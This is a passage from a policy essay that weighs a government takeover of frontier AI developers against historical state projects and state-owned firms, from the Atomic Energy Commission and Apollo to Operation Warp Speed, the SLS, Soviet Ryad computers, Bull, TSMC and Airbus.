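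The United States put nuclear electricity on the grid three and a half years after the Soviet Union and more than a year after Britain. The Soviet plant at Obninsk was tiny, though, and began operating two months before Eisenhower signed the new Act. Britain's Calder Hall was built mainly because the armed forces wanted more plutonium. Reactors that produced both plutonium and electricity became common in Britain and the Soviet Union, but the United States built only one, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Eisenhower's Atomic Power for Peace*. Hanford and other government sites already supplied material for American weapons. The United States also had plenty of cheap coal, while Britain was short of coal and expected the shortage to get worse.

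State monopolies built both foreign stations, so the United States did not fall behind because other countries left the work to private companies. The three governments owned much the same things but had different priorities. If the American government had given electricity a higher priority in 1948, it could probably have built a power station earlier without changing the law on ownership.

Shippingport also owed little to the reform. The Commission authorised the project in July 1953, more than a year before the Act, after the Defense Department cancelled a reactor for an aircraft carrier. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's reactor programme, took charge of turning that design into a power station. Westinghouse designed the reactor for the government. Duquesne Light, a Pittsburgh electricity company, provided the site and generating plant, contributed to the reactor's cost and bought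 the steam. Dresden, near Chicago, which opened in 1960, was the first large American nuclear station that a private company owned outright.

The United States won the world market despite being late. Rickover's programme had developed a reactor cooled by ordinary water under high pressure. Westinghouse sold versions of it around the world, while General Electric sold a related type in which the water boils. France gave up its own reactor design for an American one in 1969. Britain exported only two reactors of the Calder Hall type, one to Italy and one to Japan. Most reactors operating today belong to the two families that the Commission's programmes developed and American companies then sold.

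### What the monopoly displaced

The claim that state control slows development gets the most support, but only for civil power. Until 1954, companies could not own reactors or see much of the research, and the government, which controlled both, was busy with weapons. Part of the delay would have happened anyway, since uranium was scarce and companies hesitated even after Congress let them own reactors. The state programme moved fast and stayed ahead in weapons and submarine reactors, which the government did want.

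There is very little sign that the monopoly pushed companies or scientists abroad. The ban on producing fissile material abroad stopped companies from leaving, and the few scientists who went to communist countries did so for political reasons. Joan Hinton, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, moved to China in 1948 and spent most of her life there working on dairy farms. The British scientists took valuable knowledge home, but they had come for a wartime project, and most would have returned whatever Congress did.

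The threatened loss of foreign customers never fully materialised. Belgium and South Africa had some leverage because they sold uranium, and they used that leverage to ask for American technology rather than to switch to another supplier. The 1954 Act let the US government give them some of what they wanted. If the monopoly had lasted into the 1960s, when utilities began ordering reactors in large numbers, foreign manufacturers might have won many more of the orders.

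Britain's larger independent programme is the best example of a rival speeding up, and the secrecy rules contributed to it. The Soviet programme accelerated because the United States had used the bomb. A takeover of an AI developer would resemble the Soviet case more closely if other governments saw it as the start of a weapons programme.

### Where AI differs

The Manhattan Project created capabilities that no company had, whereas private companies already build the best AI models, so a takeover in 2026 would put at risk something that works. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers also did jobs that many others could learn, while a frontier developer depends on a much smaller group who can quit and find similar work nearby. The physicists at Los Alamos had similar bargaining power, and the army took this into account in how it treated them. The University of California's contract to run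 Los Alamos is therefore a better model for an AI laboratory than direct state employment.

AI also has a mass market, whereas the Commission made bombs for one customer and could refuse foreigners without losing income. A nationalised AI developer that put secrecy first, as the Commission did, would lose much of its revenue and need taxpayers to replace it.

The sums are also much larger. A government project that took the same 0.4% share of an American economy of about $30 trillion would cost about $120 billion a year. Anthropic's spending commitments of about $895 billion would fund such a project for more than seven years, although they are spread over many years. The army could build the atomic industry during a world war, but taking over several AI developers today would mean accepting obligations far larger than those of the Manhattan Project, even relative to the size of the economy.

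The most disputed part of the comparison is control over materials. Khanna objects that software contains no scarce substance like uranium. But training a frontier model requires advanced chips, and Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that these are even easier to control than nuclear materials. Each export-controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. Belfield accepts that the comparison would weaken if better methods let developers train leading models with far less computing power or spread the training across many sites.

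A government that controlled the chip supply could limit who trained the next frontier model, as the Commission limited who made plutonium. But it could do little about models whose weights were already public or stolen.

Scarcity can also end sooner than a government expects. During the war the United States and Britain tried to buy up the best uranium ore outside Soviet control, and Groves based his prediction of a long monopoly partly on that effort. The Soviet Union found enough ore elsewhere within four years. Advanced chips are harder to replace than ore, but China has the same incentive to find a substitute.

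The American lead in AI is also much shorter than the American lead in atomic energy was. When Congress passed the 1946 Act, no country outside North America had a working reactor, and Britain took almost six years to go from deciding to build a bomb to testing one. The United States could neglect civil nuclear power for several years and still dominate the market in the 1960s. China's AI developers are only months behind, and they would not have to build an industry before taking advantage of an American delay.

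## How well have states run projects with a fixed goal?

The Manhattan Project had to produce a working bomb, and everyone involved would know when it had. Supporters of a national AI project often mention other government programmes with a definite goal. The Apollo programme landed astronauts on the Moon. The Human Genome Project worked out the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA. Operation Warp Speed bought Covid-19 vaccines from drug companies before anyone knew whether they would work. Supporters less often mention the Space Launch System (SLS), NASA's current Moon rocket.

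| | Apollo | Human Genome Project | Operation Warp Speed | Space Launch System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | People on the Moon and back before 1970 | The full sequence by 2005 | 300 million vaccine doses by January 2021 | A heavy rocket flying by the end of 2016 |
| Who did the work | Companies, with NASA directing | Universities and public laboratories in six countries | Competing drug companies | Boeing and other companies, with NASA directing |
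| Result | July 1969 | April 2003 | First vaccine in December 2020, 300 million doses about three months late | First flight in November 2022 |
| Planned cost | About $20 billion | $3 billion | About $10 billion | About $10 billion by 2017 |
| Actual cost | About $25 billion | $2.7 billion | About $18 billion by the end of 2020 | $23.8 billion through 2022 |
| Main competitor | The Soviet Union, which never landed anyone | Celera, which finished a draft at the same time | China and Russia, whose vaccines came earlier | SpaceX, which sells smaller launches far more cheaply |

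### Apollo

In April 1961 President Kennedy asked which space project the United States could win. Wernher von Braun, who led the development of NASA's large rockets, recommended a Moon landing because it would take a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviet Union had, so the Soviet lead in space would be little advantage. Kennedy announced the goal on 25 May. He had chosen it partly because his engineers thought the United States could reach it first, so the project was more likely to succeed from the start.

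NASA's budget peaked in 1966 at 4.4% of federal spending, a share that would come to more than $300 billion a year today. Most of the money went to companies. In 1965 contractors and universities employed about 377,000 people on NASA's programmes, while the agency employed only about 34,000. Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas each built one stage of the Saturn V rocket, and Grumman built the lunar lander.

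NASA's engineers had built rockets themselves and could judge what the companies delivered, though they missed some serious faults. In January 1967 a fire in North American's command module killed three astronauts during a ground test. NASA had the module redesigned and still met the deadline. It had saved time by deciding in 1963 to test all the Saturn V's stages together on its first flight, instead of adding them one at a time.

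The Soviet Moon programme was also state-run, and it failed. The leadership did not commit to a landing until August 1964, three years after Kennedy did. It then split the money between two design bureaus with separate Moon projects, one led by Sergei Korolev and the other by Vladimir Chelomei. Korolev also quarrelled over fuel with the country's leading engine designer, so his N1 rocket had to use 30 smaller engines from a bureau that had specialised in aircraft. The Soviet Union never built a stand to test the whole first stage, and all four N1 launches between 1969 and 1972 failed. Rivalry between suppliers did little to help the programme, because nobody with enough authority chose between them in time.

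American space spending started to fall three years before the first Moon landing. By 1975 NASA received less than 1% of the federal budget. It had cancelled the last three planned landings and stopped making the Saturn V. Nobody travelled beyond low Earth orbit between December 1972 and April 2026. The United States could cut back without losing its lead because no other country was close to landing people on the Moon. A state AI laboratory that cut back in the same way after one success would lose a seven-month lead in the first year.

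### The Human Genome Project and Celera

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a 15-year programme, funded mainly by the US government and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity. By early 1998 its laboratories had mapped the genome but sequenced only a few percent of it. That May the biologist Craig Venter and a maker of scientific instruments announced that a new company, later named Celera, would sequence the genome in three years for $200 million to $300 million.

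The Wellcome Trust responded within days by doubling its funding for sequencing. By autumn the public project had promised a rough draft by the end of 2001 and the finished sequence by 2003, two years earlier than planned. In March 1999 it brought the deadline for the draft forward again, to spring 2000, and concentrated the work in its five largest centres. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House on 26 June 2000.

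Competition from Celera probably explains much of this acceleration, but better machines also helped. Celera's parent company sold the same new automatic sequencers to both Celera and the public project.

Celera spent a tenth as much as the public programme, but it used the programme's data. In 1996 the public laboratories had agreed to post new sequences online within 24 hours, and Celera combined these with its own. It had planned to read the genome ten times for accuracy but read it about five times. Leaders of the public project later argued that Celera could not have assembled its version without their data, which Celera's scientists disputed. The public programme's $3 billion also paid for maps, new methods and the genomes of other organisms, such as yeast and a roundworm.

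The public project could not use Celera's data in return. Celera charged companies for access and did not let academics redistribute what they downloaded. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2013) compared genes that Celera sequenced first with genes that had been public from the start. Celera's restrictions on a gene lasted at most about two years, until the public project sequenced it too. The restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20–30%, and the gap persisted for years after the restrictions ended.

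To check whether Celera's genes were simply less interesting to researchers, Williams also followed the same genes over time and found that work on them increased once they became public. The restrictions were contract terms, not patents. In a later study, Williams and Bhaven Sampat found that patents on genes had no measurable effect on later research.

This is good evidence that closing off basic data slows everyone else down. It supports public ownership only if the public owner publishes. The Atomic Energy Commission mostly did not, and a nationalised AI developer might not either.

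### Operation Warp Speed

The Trump administration announced Operation Warp Speed in May 2020. Drug companies normally wait for trial results before building factories, because most candidates fail. Warp Speed paid for doses in advance so that companies could start production during the trials. If a vaccine failed, the government would lose much of the money, but starting production early would not have caused months of delay.

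The terms differed from company to company. Moderna, a small American firm that had never brought a product to market, got nearly $1 billion for development and another $1.5 billion for its first 100 million doses. Pfizer took no development money from the programme, but it had a $1.95 billion contract that paid only if regulators authorised the vaccine and the company delivered it. Officials also used the Defense Production Act to give vaccine makers priority for scarce supplies, but they did not take over any company.

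The government reduced its risk by backing three types of vaccine, with two companies working on each. American regulators authorised Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines in December 2020 and Johnson & Johnson's in February 2021, but not Novavax's until July 2022. They never authorised the vaccines from AstraZeneca or from Sanofi and GSK. Sanofi was one of the world's most experienced vaccine makers, but its first version produced too weak an immune response in older people. If the government had funded only Sanofi, the choice would have looked prudent in May 2020, but it would have had no vaccine a year later.

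Foreign programmes were sometimes faster. Russia registered a vaccine in August 2020 after testing it on 76 people, and China began giving its own vaccines to selected groups that summer, before large trials had finished. Sinovac's vaccine, one of the main Chinese ones, prevented about half of symptomatic cases in a Brazilian trial, while Pfizer's and Moderna's prevented about 95% in their own trials. The German company BioNTech designed Pfizer's vaccine and began work in January, four months before Warp Speed was created. Warp Speed therefore deserves more credit for fast manufacturing than for the science, much of which rested on decades of publicly funded research.

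### The Space Launch System

Congress ordered the SLS in 2010 and told NASA to reuse Space Shuttle parts and contracts where it could. Development began in November 2011, with a first flight planned for 2016, according to Digital Journal. The rocket flew six years late. Despite the reuse of Shuttle technology, the contracts for its engines and boosters had grown by about $6 billion and fallen more than six years behind schedule by 2023, according to SpaceNews.

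NASA's independent auditor, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), found that the agency had spent $23.8 billion on its moon rocket through 2022 (NASA OIG, 2023). It estimated in testimony to Congress that each of the first four missions would cost at least $4.2 billion to launch, including the Orion crew capsule and ground equipment but excluding $42 billion already spent on development. Pashankar (2026) reports in *Boeing's moon rocket faces uncertain future under Trump's NASA* that a trip costs about four times what NASA first estimated. NASA hoped that a new contract would halve the rocket's price, but its auditors called this "highly unrealistic" and expected the rocket alone to keep costing more than $2 billion, according to SpaceNews.

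New Space Economy's *The End of NASA Exceptionalism* contrasts this with about $90 million for a Falcon Heavy, SpaceX's largest rocket in regular service. A Falcon Heavy cannot send the Orion capsule to the Moon, so Europa Clipper, a probe to one of Jupiter's moons, offers a fairer comparison. Congress had required NASA to launch it on the SLS but later dropped the requirement, and in 2021 NASA bought a Falcon Heavy launch for about $178 million. The probe left in October 2024 and will take five and a half years to arrive instead of less than three, but the switch saved NASA perhaps $2 billion.

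In February and March 2026, NASA dropped a planned upgrade of its SLS rocket and paused work on a planned lunar-orbit space station. NASA OIG's *Interim Memorandum, NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026) examines four of the affected systems. The combined value of their contracts had grown from nearly $2.8 billion to $5.9 billion, and delivery dates had slipped by up to seven years.

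One of the four was a launch tower. NASA hired the engineering company Bechtel to build it in 2019 for $383 million, before engineers had settled the design of the rocket stage that made a new tower necessary. Bechtel underestimated the work, and NASA had to pay for the mistake because the contract was cost-plus, which means it reimbursed the company's expenses and added a fee. The contract had reached almost $1.6 billion when NASA stopped work. Jspace News' *NASA's fiscal 2026 net cost rose 4% to $24.7 billion* (2026) reports that the agency has since removed $1.6 billion of work on the tower from its assets.

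Fixed-price contracts, which make the company pay for overruns, are only a partial solution. In 2021, NASA agreed a fixed price with Northrop Grumman for a living module on the lunar station. Three years later, NASA returned to a cost-plus contract because the fixed price was hard to manage while the module was still in development. Schedule analyses had put the chance of meeting the original launch date below 1%.

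Companies that design and own their own spacecraft are often late too. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *NASA* (2026) that key tests for the first commercial crewed lunar lander were more than a year behind schedule. Ex Terra JSC's *Auditors Flag Cost Overruns, Safety Gaps in NASA's Moon Lander Programs* reports that commercial deliveries of cargo to the Moon have run $208 million over budget and at least 14 months late on average. Spaceflight Now's *NASA head urges new launcher for Blue Origin's moon landers* (2026) reported that NASA began looking for another rocket to launch Blue Origin's lander when the company's New Glenn rocket exploded in 2026.

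NASA copes with such failures better when it has a second supplier. In 2014 it hired both Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing's Starliner capsule developed faults on its first crewed flight in June 2024, and its two astronauts came home on a SpaceX Dragon, according to NASA OIG's *2025 Report on NASA's Top Management and Performance Challenges* (2026). CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reports that NASA will choose between SpaceX's and Blue Origin's lunar landers after tests show which is better. NASA has no alternative to the SLS rocket, because no other rocket on the market can yet do the same job.

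The SLS works, and in April 2026 it sent four astronauts around the Moon. It has also been very hard to cancel. Pashankar writes that the Artemis programme, which includes the SLS, has suppliers in all 50 states. When the White House proposed in 2025 to end the SLS after three flights, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led a successful effort to restore about $6.7 billion for the programme. According to Payload, NASA now plans for at least two commercial providers to launch its crewed Moon missions, starting with the sixth Artemis flight.

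The lost time has helped China. Apollo missions flew about five months apart on average, while the first two Artemis flights were more than three years apart, according to Michigan Public (2026). *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026* (Cowing, 2026) reproduces a speech in which Isaacman said that China, which first put an astronaut into orbit in 2003, could land people on the Moon within three years. He partly blamed "institutional inertia" and promised no more programmes "too big to fail, too costly to succeed". China kept going while the United States slowed down, but American space work did not move there.

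Boeing, a private company, builds most of the SLS, and SpaceX grew with the help of NASA contracts, so the contrast between them offers little evidence about who should own a company. It is more useful for judging how a project is affected by who controls the design, who pays for mistakes and whether the buyer can switch suppliers. Nationalising an AI developer would put all the risk of overruns on the government, and merging the developers into one project would also leave the government without an alternative supplier.

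### The projects people forget

Two months before he announced the goal of landing on the Moon, Kennedy cancelled a nuclear-powered bomber. The government had spent 15 years and about $1 billion on it. Nobody proposes the bomber project as a model for AI. Picking examples from the programmes people remember biases the selection towards successes, because people forget most failures.

Other failures had equally clear goals. In 1980 Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to help industry make the equivalent of 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987, mostly from coal and shale. Oil prices fell, and Congress abolished the corporation after it had supported only a handful of plants. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas. The estimated cost had risen from $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion, and the government had spent about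 $2 billion.

GAO's *NASA* (2025) covers a wider sample, 53 major NASA projects since 2009. It concludes that most avoided significant overruns, while three caused almost half of the total overrun. All three belonged to the Artemis programme, according to NASA OIG. Cowing's *GAO* (2025) quotes a count in which 30 of the 53 stayed below the 15% overrun that NASA must by law report to Congress. So the SLS is no more typical than Apollo. These figures somewhat understate cost growth, because NASA fixes the cost estimate only after the preliminary design, so they exclude earlier increases.

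*How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, uses Flyvbjerg's data on more than 16,000 public and private projects in 136 countries, the largest general collection. Of these projects, 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. Solar farms overran their budgets by 1% on average, computing projects by 73% and nuclear power stations by 120%. Projects that repeat one simple unit many times do best. Building data centres resembles that kind of work more than training a new model does.

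Those totals combine state and company projects. An earlier study by Flyvbjerg and two colleagues, *What Causes Cost Overrun in Transport Infrastructure Projects?* (2004), separated them for a small group of bridges and tunnels. Average overruns were about 34% for private owners, 23% for ordinary public bodies and 110% for state-owned enterprises. The sample is too small for the exact figures to mean much, but they don't support the idea that public ownership always costs more.

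The record looks worse for programmes meant to create commercial technology. In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), the economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll examined six American programmes, including a supersonic airliner, the Space Shuttle and synthetic fuels. They judged only the communications satellite programme clearly worth the money. They found that programmes became hard to stop once contracts had spread across enough congressional districts, as later happened with the SLS.

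Selection bias also affects the private side of the comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic are the survivors among many companies that tried to build leading models, and a typical AI start-up would compare much less favourably with Apollo. But the government would take over one of the survivors, so their record is the right one to compare with what a state laboratory could achieve.

### When do states do well?

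One common explanation is that states succeed when the goal is fixed, the money is assured and several suppliers compete. The table applies this explanation to the four projects and two of the failures.

| Project | Fixed goal? | Assured money? | Competing suppliers? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Yes | Yes, until the goal was near | Only when bidding | Success |
| Human Genome Project | Yes | Yes | An outside rival from 1998 | Success |
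| Operation Warp Speed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Success, slightly late |
| Space Launch System | The rocket was fixed, but its destination kept changing | Yes | No | Works, but very late and costly |
| Super Collider | Yes | No | Partly | Cancelled |
| Nuclear bomber | No, its military purpose shifted | Uneven | Yes, two engine teams | Cancelled |

The explanation fits reasonably well, but six hand-picked cases cannot prove it, and people devised it after seeing the results. Assured money is the weakest part of it. The Super Collider failed without assured money, but the SLS had it for 15 years, and guaranteed payment seems to have removed much of the pressure to finish. Warp Speed offered Pfizer an equally certain price but paid only on delivery, which may be the more important difference.

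In each successful case, someone was trying to reach the goal first, though the competition took different forms. Once NASA had awarded the Apollo contracts, each major part had a single builder, and the competitive pressure came from the Soviet Union. The genome project had an unwelcome competitor in Celera, a private company. The SLS had little such competition until China became a serious contender to land astronauts on the Moon.

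The explanation also leaves out whether anyone knew how to do the job. In 1961 von Braun could describe the rocket he needed, and the genome scientists had a slow method they had to speed up. The bomber's engineers never found a way to shield the crew from the reactor without making the aircraft too heavy, and no amount of money or rivalry would have guaranteed that they found one.

### Does frontier AI have a fixed goal?

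Frontier developers compete to have the best model, which changes every few weeks. Kennedy's goal stayed the same for eight years, so NASA could freeze its designs and give each company a specification to meet. An AI laboratory that froze its plans for even one year would probably finish with a model its competitors had already overtaken.

The congressional commission that called for a Manhattan Project for AI named as its goal AI that matches people at every mental task, but there is no agreed test for this. Models already beat experts at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy, so officials under pressure could choose a convenient test and declare the goal met, which nobody could have done with a Moon landing. When a state laboratory did reach the goal, its foreign competitors would still be only months behind.

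AI might have something like a finish line if AI systems took over research completely, because the first developer to reach that point might improve its models so quickly that nobody else could catch up. A crash programme to get there first would then make more sense, since the winner would not need another such effort to stay ahead. But nobody knows whether progress would accelerate that much, or whether a shortage of chips would hold it back. Engineers also cannot yet describe the finished system as von Braun could describe his rocket. The developers are already racing towards automated research, so a government that interrupted the leader to start its own programme could easily get there later.

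Some narrower jobs in AI do have goals that a government could write into a contract. It could ask for a data centre that professional hackers can't break into when they test it, or a set amount of new electricity supply by a certain date. Without owning any of the companies, officials could pay several to try, then reward only those that met the goal, much as Warp Speed did with Pfizer.

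## How well have state-owned firms kept up in fast-moving industries?

A government cannot contract for a lasting lead over every AI competitor the way it can for a secure data centre. Makers of computers, chips and airliners also had to keep up with competitors for decades, and governments owned or financed several of them. Soviet and French computer makers fell behind despite state money, while the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and Europe's Airbus overtook private American companies.

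### The Soviet copy of IBM's computers

The Soviet Union built computers early but fell behind the United States in producing them. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) dates the first Soviet stored-program electronic computer, the MESM, to 1951, two years after Britain's first and one year after the first American ones. No other country in continental Europe had built one by then. But IBM made more than 14,000 computers of one transistor-based family between 1960 and 1963, while Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of the M-20 and its transistor version in about 15 years.

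Customers explain much of the difference between American and Soviet computing. American office-machine companies had salesmen who learned what businesses wanted, and meeting those demands often led to technical advances. Soviet factories had no such sales force and built machines mainly for scientific calculation. Goodman adds that the Soviet military could have insisted on better computers but gave them a low priority.

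In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. *How IBM Won* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2025) uses declassified archives to show that by 1967 the Soviet leadership accepted that its own efforts to catch up had failed. The ministry in charge gave the engineer V. K. Levin six months to plan a compatible Soviet family.

In the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*, Levin recalls why the Soviet Union copied IBM. Large British, German and American companies had adopted similar designs, so the idea looked sound. Soviet bookshops already sold translated IBM manuals. A faithful copy could run IBM's programs, and nobody in the country had seriously tried to write comparable ones. Officials considered licences from Britain's ICL and Germany's Siemens, but never received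 the foreign currency to pay for them. They settled on System/360 only at the end of 1969, more than five years after IBM had announced it.

Levin had helped make the decision he was defending. Some of his colleagues found copying degrading. Bodrova and Kalinov conclude that the leadership ignored alternatives from leading scientists, and they also blame ministries that put their own interests first.

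The Soviet Union persuaded five reluctant East European allies to join its Ryad ("series") computer project. Officials spoke of making 12,000 to 15,000 machines between 1971 and 1975. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) judged the project at least three years late and expected only a few hundred machines in 1975. It cited Soviet sources who said 300,000 people were working on Ryad, when the whole American computer industry employed about 172,000. Factories could not make enough integrated circuits or magnetic disks, and no single authority coordinated the work. The main plant in Minsk, which was supposed to switch to Ryad, planned to triple its output of an obsolete model instead.

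Two generations of Soviet Ryad computers each reached users seven to eight years after the IBM machines they imitated, according to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985). The gap was about four years longer after accounting for quality, price and the number of machines. These are US intelligence estimates of a rival, but delivery dates are easier to check than most secrets. The steady delay fits the simple model described earlier, in which a follower that only copies stays a fixed distance behind. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) predicted that the gap would widen, because the Soviet Union had committed itself to staying compatible with IBM's older designs.

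The Soviet Union copied foreign computers because it was already behind, so copying did not create the gap. An original Soviet design would have needed the same scarce components. The whole Soviet economy was state-owned, and Western export controls limited what it could buy. A nationalised American AI developer could still buy from private suppliers, so the Ryad computer programme is weak evidence about how such a company would perform. It is better evidence of what happens when officials choose the technology and customers cannot go elsewhere.

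### France's computer makers

In the mid-1960s the United States refused to license the export of a Control Data supercomputer to France's atomic energy commission, which wanted it for work on a hydrogen bomb. General Electric had recently bought control of Bull, the largest French computer maker. President de Gaulle responded in 1966 with the Plan Calcul, a programme to build a French computer industry.

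The plan's main creation, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII), belonged to private industrial groups but relied on subsidies and government orders. It began with American designs under licence and then developed its own. CII sold only about a hundred of its largest computer, the Iris 80, but eventually sold nearly 8,000 of the Mitra 15, a small computer with much less protection from competitors. Small computers sell in larger numbers anyway, so the comparison doesn't prove that protection held back the larger machine, but the protected computers were never a threat to IBM.

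CII then formed a European joint venture, Unidata, with Siemens and the Dutch company Philips. Unidata shipped its first computers in 1974, the year France elected Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who opposed the Plan Calcul. One of CII's shareholders also objected to Siemens's influence. Giscard's election helped lead to France's withdrawal from Unidata before anyone could tell whether the strategy worked. In 1976 CII merged with Bull, which by then belonged partly to the American company Honeywell.

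President Mitterrand's government nationalised Bull in 1982, along with several industrial groups and most large banks. Bull was already losing money and far smaller than IBM. It made modest profits in the mid-1980s after the state provided capital and appointed new managers. Late in the decade it took over much of Honeywell's computer business and bought Zenith Data Systems, an American maker of personal computers. At the time, customers were abandoning large proprietary machines and personal computer prices were falling.

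*EC opens inquiry into Bull state aid* (Marshall, 1993) reported that Bull had lost 15 billion francs in three years. The French government gave the company 2.5 billion francs in February 1993 and planned to give it another 8.6 billion, according to CORDIS's *Commission approves State aid for Groupe Bull*. This aid equalled nearly three-quarters of the losses. The European Commission approved it in 1994, and France agreed to restructure the company.

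The economist János Kornai called this kind of rescue a soft budget constraint. Managers spend less carefully when they expect the state to cover their losses. But the same change in the market also hurt Bull's private competitors. IBM lost about $16 billion between 1991 and 1993, roughly a quarter of a year's sales, while Bull's loss of 15 billion francs was about half a year's sales. Wang, a private American computer maker, went bankrupt in 1992. State ownership probably made Bull's losses larger, and it certainly kept the company in business.

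Bull still depended on the state after privatisation. France sold most of its shares in the company in the mid-1990s, but Bull ran into trouble again in 1999 and needed a €450 million government loan in 2002. By 2004 the state held only 2.9% of the company, according to the European Commission.

The French technology company Atos bought Bull in 2014, and the French state bought Bull back from Atos on 31 March 2026. The price was up to €404 million, of which €104 million depends on later results (Atos Group, 2026). Bull now makes supercomputers, including ones for nuclear weapons research. It has about 3,000 employees and €720 million in revenue (AFP, *French state buys nuclear supercomputer firm*, 2026).

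Since the purchase, Bull has won a €387.8 million contract for an AI supercomputer in Finland, according to 24matins' *Bull livrera LUMI-AI, un supercalculateur européen en Finlande de 387,8 millions d'euros* (2026). It has also doubled production capacity at its Angers factory, as Boursorama's *Supercalculateurs* (2026) reported in October. The contract is worth more than half of Bull's annual revenue, but the buyers are public bodies, and Bull must have started both projects before the state took over. Eight months is too short to judge the new owner.

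### How Taiwan founded TSMC

Taiwan's government helped to create TSMC, which now makes most of the world's advanced chips. In 1973 it set up a public research institute, ITRI, which licensed an already outdated chipmaking process from the American company RCA in 1976. ITRI sent several dozen engineers to RCA to learn the process in person, so they brought back practical know-how as well as documents. ITRI then built a pilot factory.

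In 1985 Taiwan's government recruited Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, to run ITRI, and soon asked him to start a chip company. Chang proposed that it make only chips that other companies designed. Chris Miller recounts in *Chip War* (2022) that Intel and Texas Instruments declined to invest. When the company, TSMC, opened in 1987, the government supplied about 48% of the capital. Philips put in about 28% and licensed its technology to TSMC, and officials pressed wealthy Taiwanese families to provide most of the rest.

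The state was the largest shareholder, but Chang and other experienced industry managers ran TSMC as a commercial company. Most of its customers were foreign and could take their orders elsewhere. The government later sold most of its shares and now owns about 6%. In 2025 TSMC had about 70% of the world market for making chips to other companies' designs.

The approach that produced TSMC also produced less successful companies. Vanguard, which also grew out of ITRI's research, began making memory chips in 1994, lost money and left that business. Malaysia's state investment fund founded SilTerra in the 1990s to make chips under contract, as TSMC does, using licensed American technology. SilTerra never came close to the most advanced processes, and the fund sold it in 2021.

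### Airbus

European governments had an unpromising record in airliners when France and Germany founded Airbus in 1970. Britain and France were spending heavily on Concorde, a supersonic aircraft that only their own state airlines ever flew in regular service. Airbus began as a partnership between a French state company and private German ones. State-owned Spanish and British manufacturers joined during the 1970s.

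The first plan for the A300 was a 300-seat aircraft with a new Rolls-Royce engine, which Britain had made a condition of its support. Roger Béteille, the chief engineer, consulted airlines and reduced it to about 250 seats, which allowed it to use existing engines. The British government withdrew in 1969, but a British company stayed on to build the wings. The A300 had a wide cabin and two engines instead of three or four, and no American manufacturer had an equivalent.

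Governments paid for much of the development of Airbus aircraft through launch loans, which Airbus repaid from a charge on each aircraft sold. If an aircraft sold badly, the governments lost some or all of their money. Private lenders would have demanded a much higher return for that risk. A 1992 agreement with the United States limited the loans to a third of an aircraft's development cost.

Airbus sold very few aircraft at first. By 1995 it accounted for about a third of the large airliners delivered by Airbus, Boeing and McDonnell Douglas, and in 2003 it overtook Boeing, delivering 305 aircraft to Boeing's 281. Boeing led again from 2012 to 2018, but fell behind after two crashes led to the grounding of its 737 MAX. In 2025 Airbus delivered 793 aircraft and Boeing 600. France, Germany and Spain now hold about a quarter of Airbus's shares between them, and a 2013 reform ended their veto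 over the company's strategy.

In 2004 the United States complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the loans, and the European Union complained about American support for Boeing. The WTO found that both sides had given illegal subsidies. It let the United States impose tariffs on $7.5 billion of European trade a year, and the EU on $4 billion of American trade. Both sides suspended the tariffs in 2021. The rulings support the view that Airbus could not have launched its aircraft when it did on commercial terms, but they also show that Boeing, its private competitor, had public help.

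### What the two leaders did differently

| Company or project | What the state did | Who chose the technology | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryad | Owned it from the start | Ministries | None for Soviet customers |
| CII | Subsidised a new private company | Managers, within a state plan | IBM, but with protected orders |
| Bull after 1982 | Took over a struggling company | Managers, often using foreign designs | IBM and many others |
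| TSMC | Founded it with private partners | Experienced private managers | Foreign chipmakers |
| Airbus | Founded it with private partners and lent it money | Engineers who consulted airlines | Boeing and two other American companies |

TSMC and Airbus entered the market with something the established companies did not offer, whereas CII and Bull mostly sold alternatives to IBM's products. TSMC and Airbus also depended on foreign customers who had no patriotic reason to buy from them, so their governments could not hide a bad product by buying it themselves. Competition alone does not explain the results, since Bull faced plenty of it, and neither does letting managers choose the technology.

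Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and Airbus later misjudged the market with little government interference. It stopped making its largest aircraft, the A380, in 2021 after delivering only 251. Airbus survived because its smaller aircraft were selling well. A laboratory with one leading model would not have that protection.

### What the statistics show

Studies of larger samples mostly find that private ownership works better. In *From State to Market* (2001), William Megginson and Jeffry Netter surveyed the research on privatisation and concluded that private firms are generally more efficient and profitable than comparable state-owned ones. They combined three studies covering about 200 companies in rich and poor countries, before and after privatisation. Average profits rose from about 9% of sales to about 13%, and output per worker rose in roughly four-fifths of the companies.

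These figures probably exaggerate the effect of the sale. Governments prefer to sell companies that investors want, and they often cut costs first. Kathryn Dewenter and Paul Malatesta (2001), in *State-Owned and Privately Owned Firms*, found that much of the improvement came in the years before privatisation. A determined government may be able to improve a company it still owns, or governments may just wait for good years to sell.

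Comparisons between state and private firms have the opposite problem, because states often take over companies that are already failing. Suppose a private company makes an annual loss equal to 10% of its sales, and the government takes it over and halves the loss. The company would still look bad beside private firms with profits of 5% of sales, even though the takeover had helped it. Bull was in decline before 1982, so comparing its later losses with other companies' profits would overstate the state's responsibility for them.

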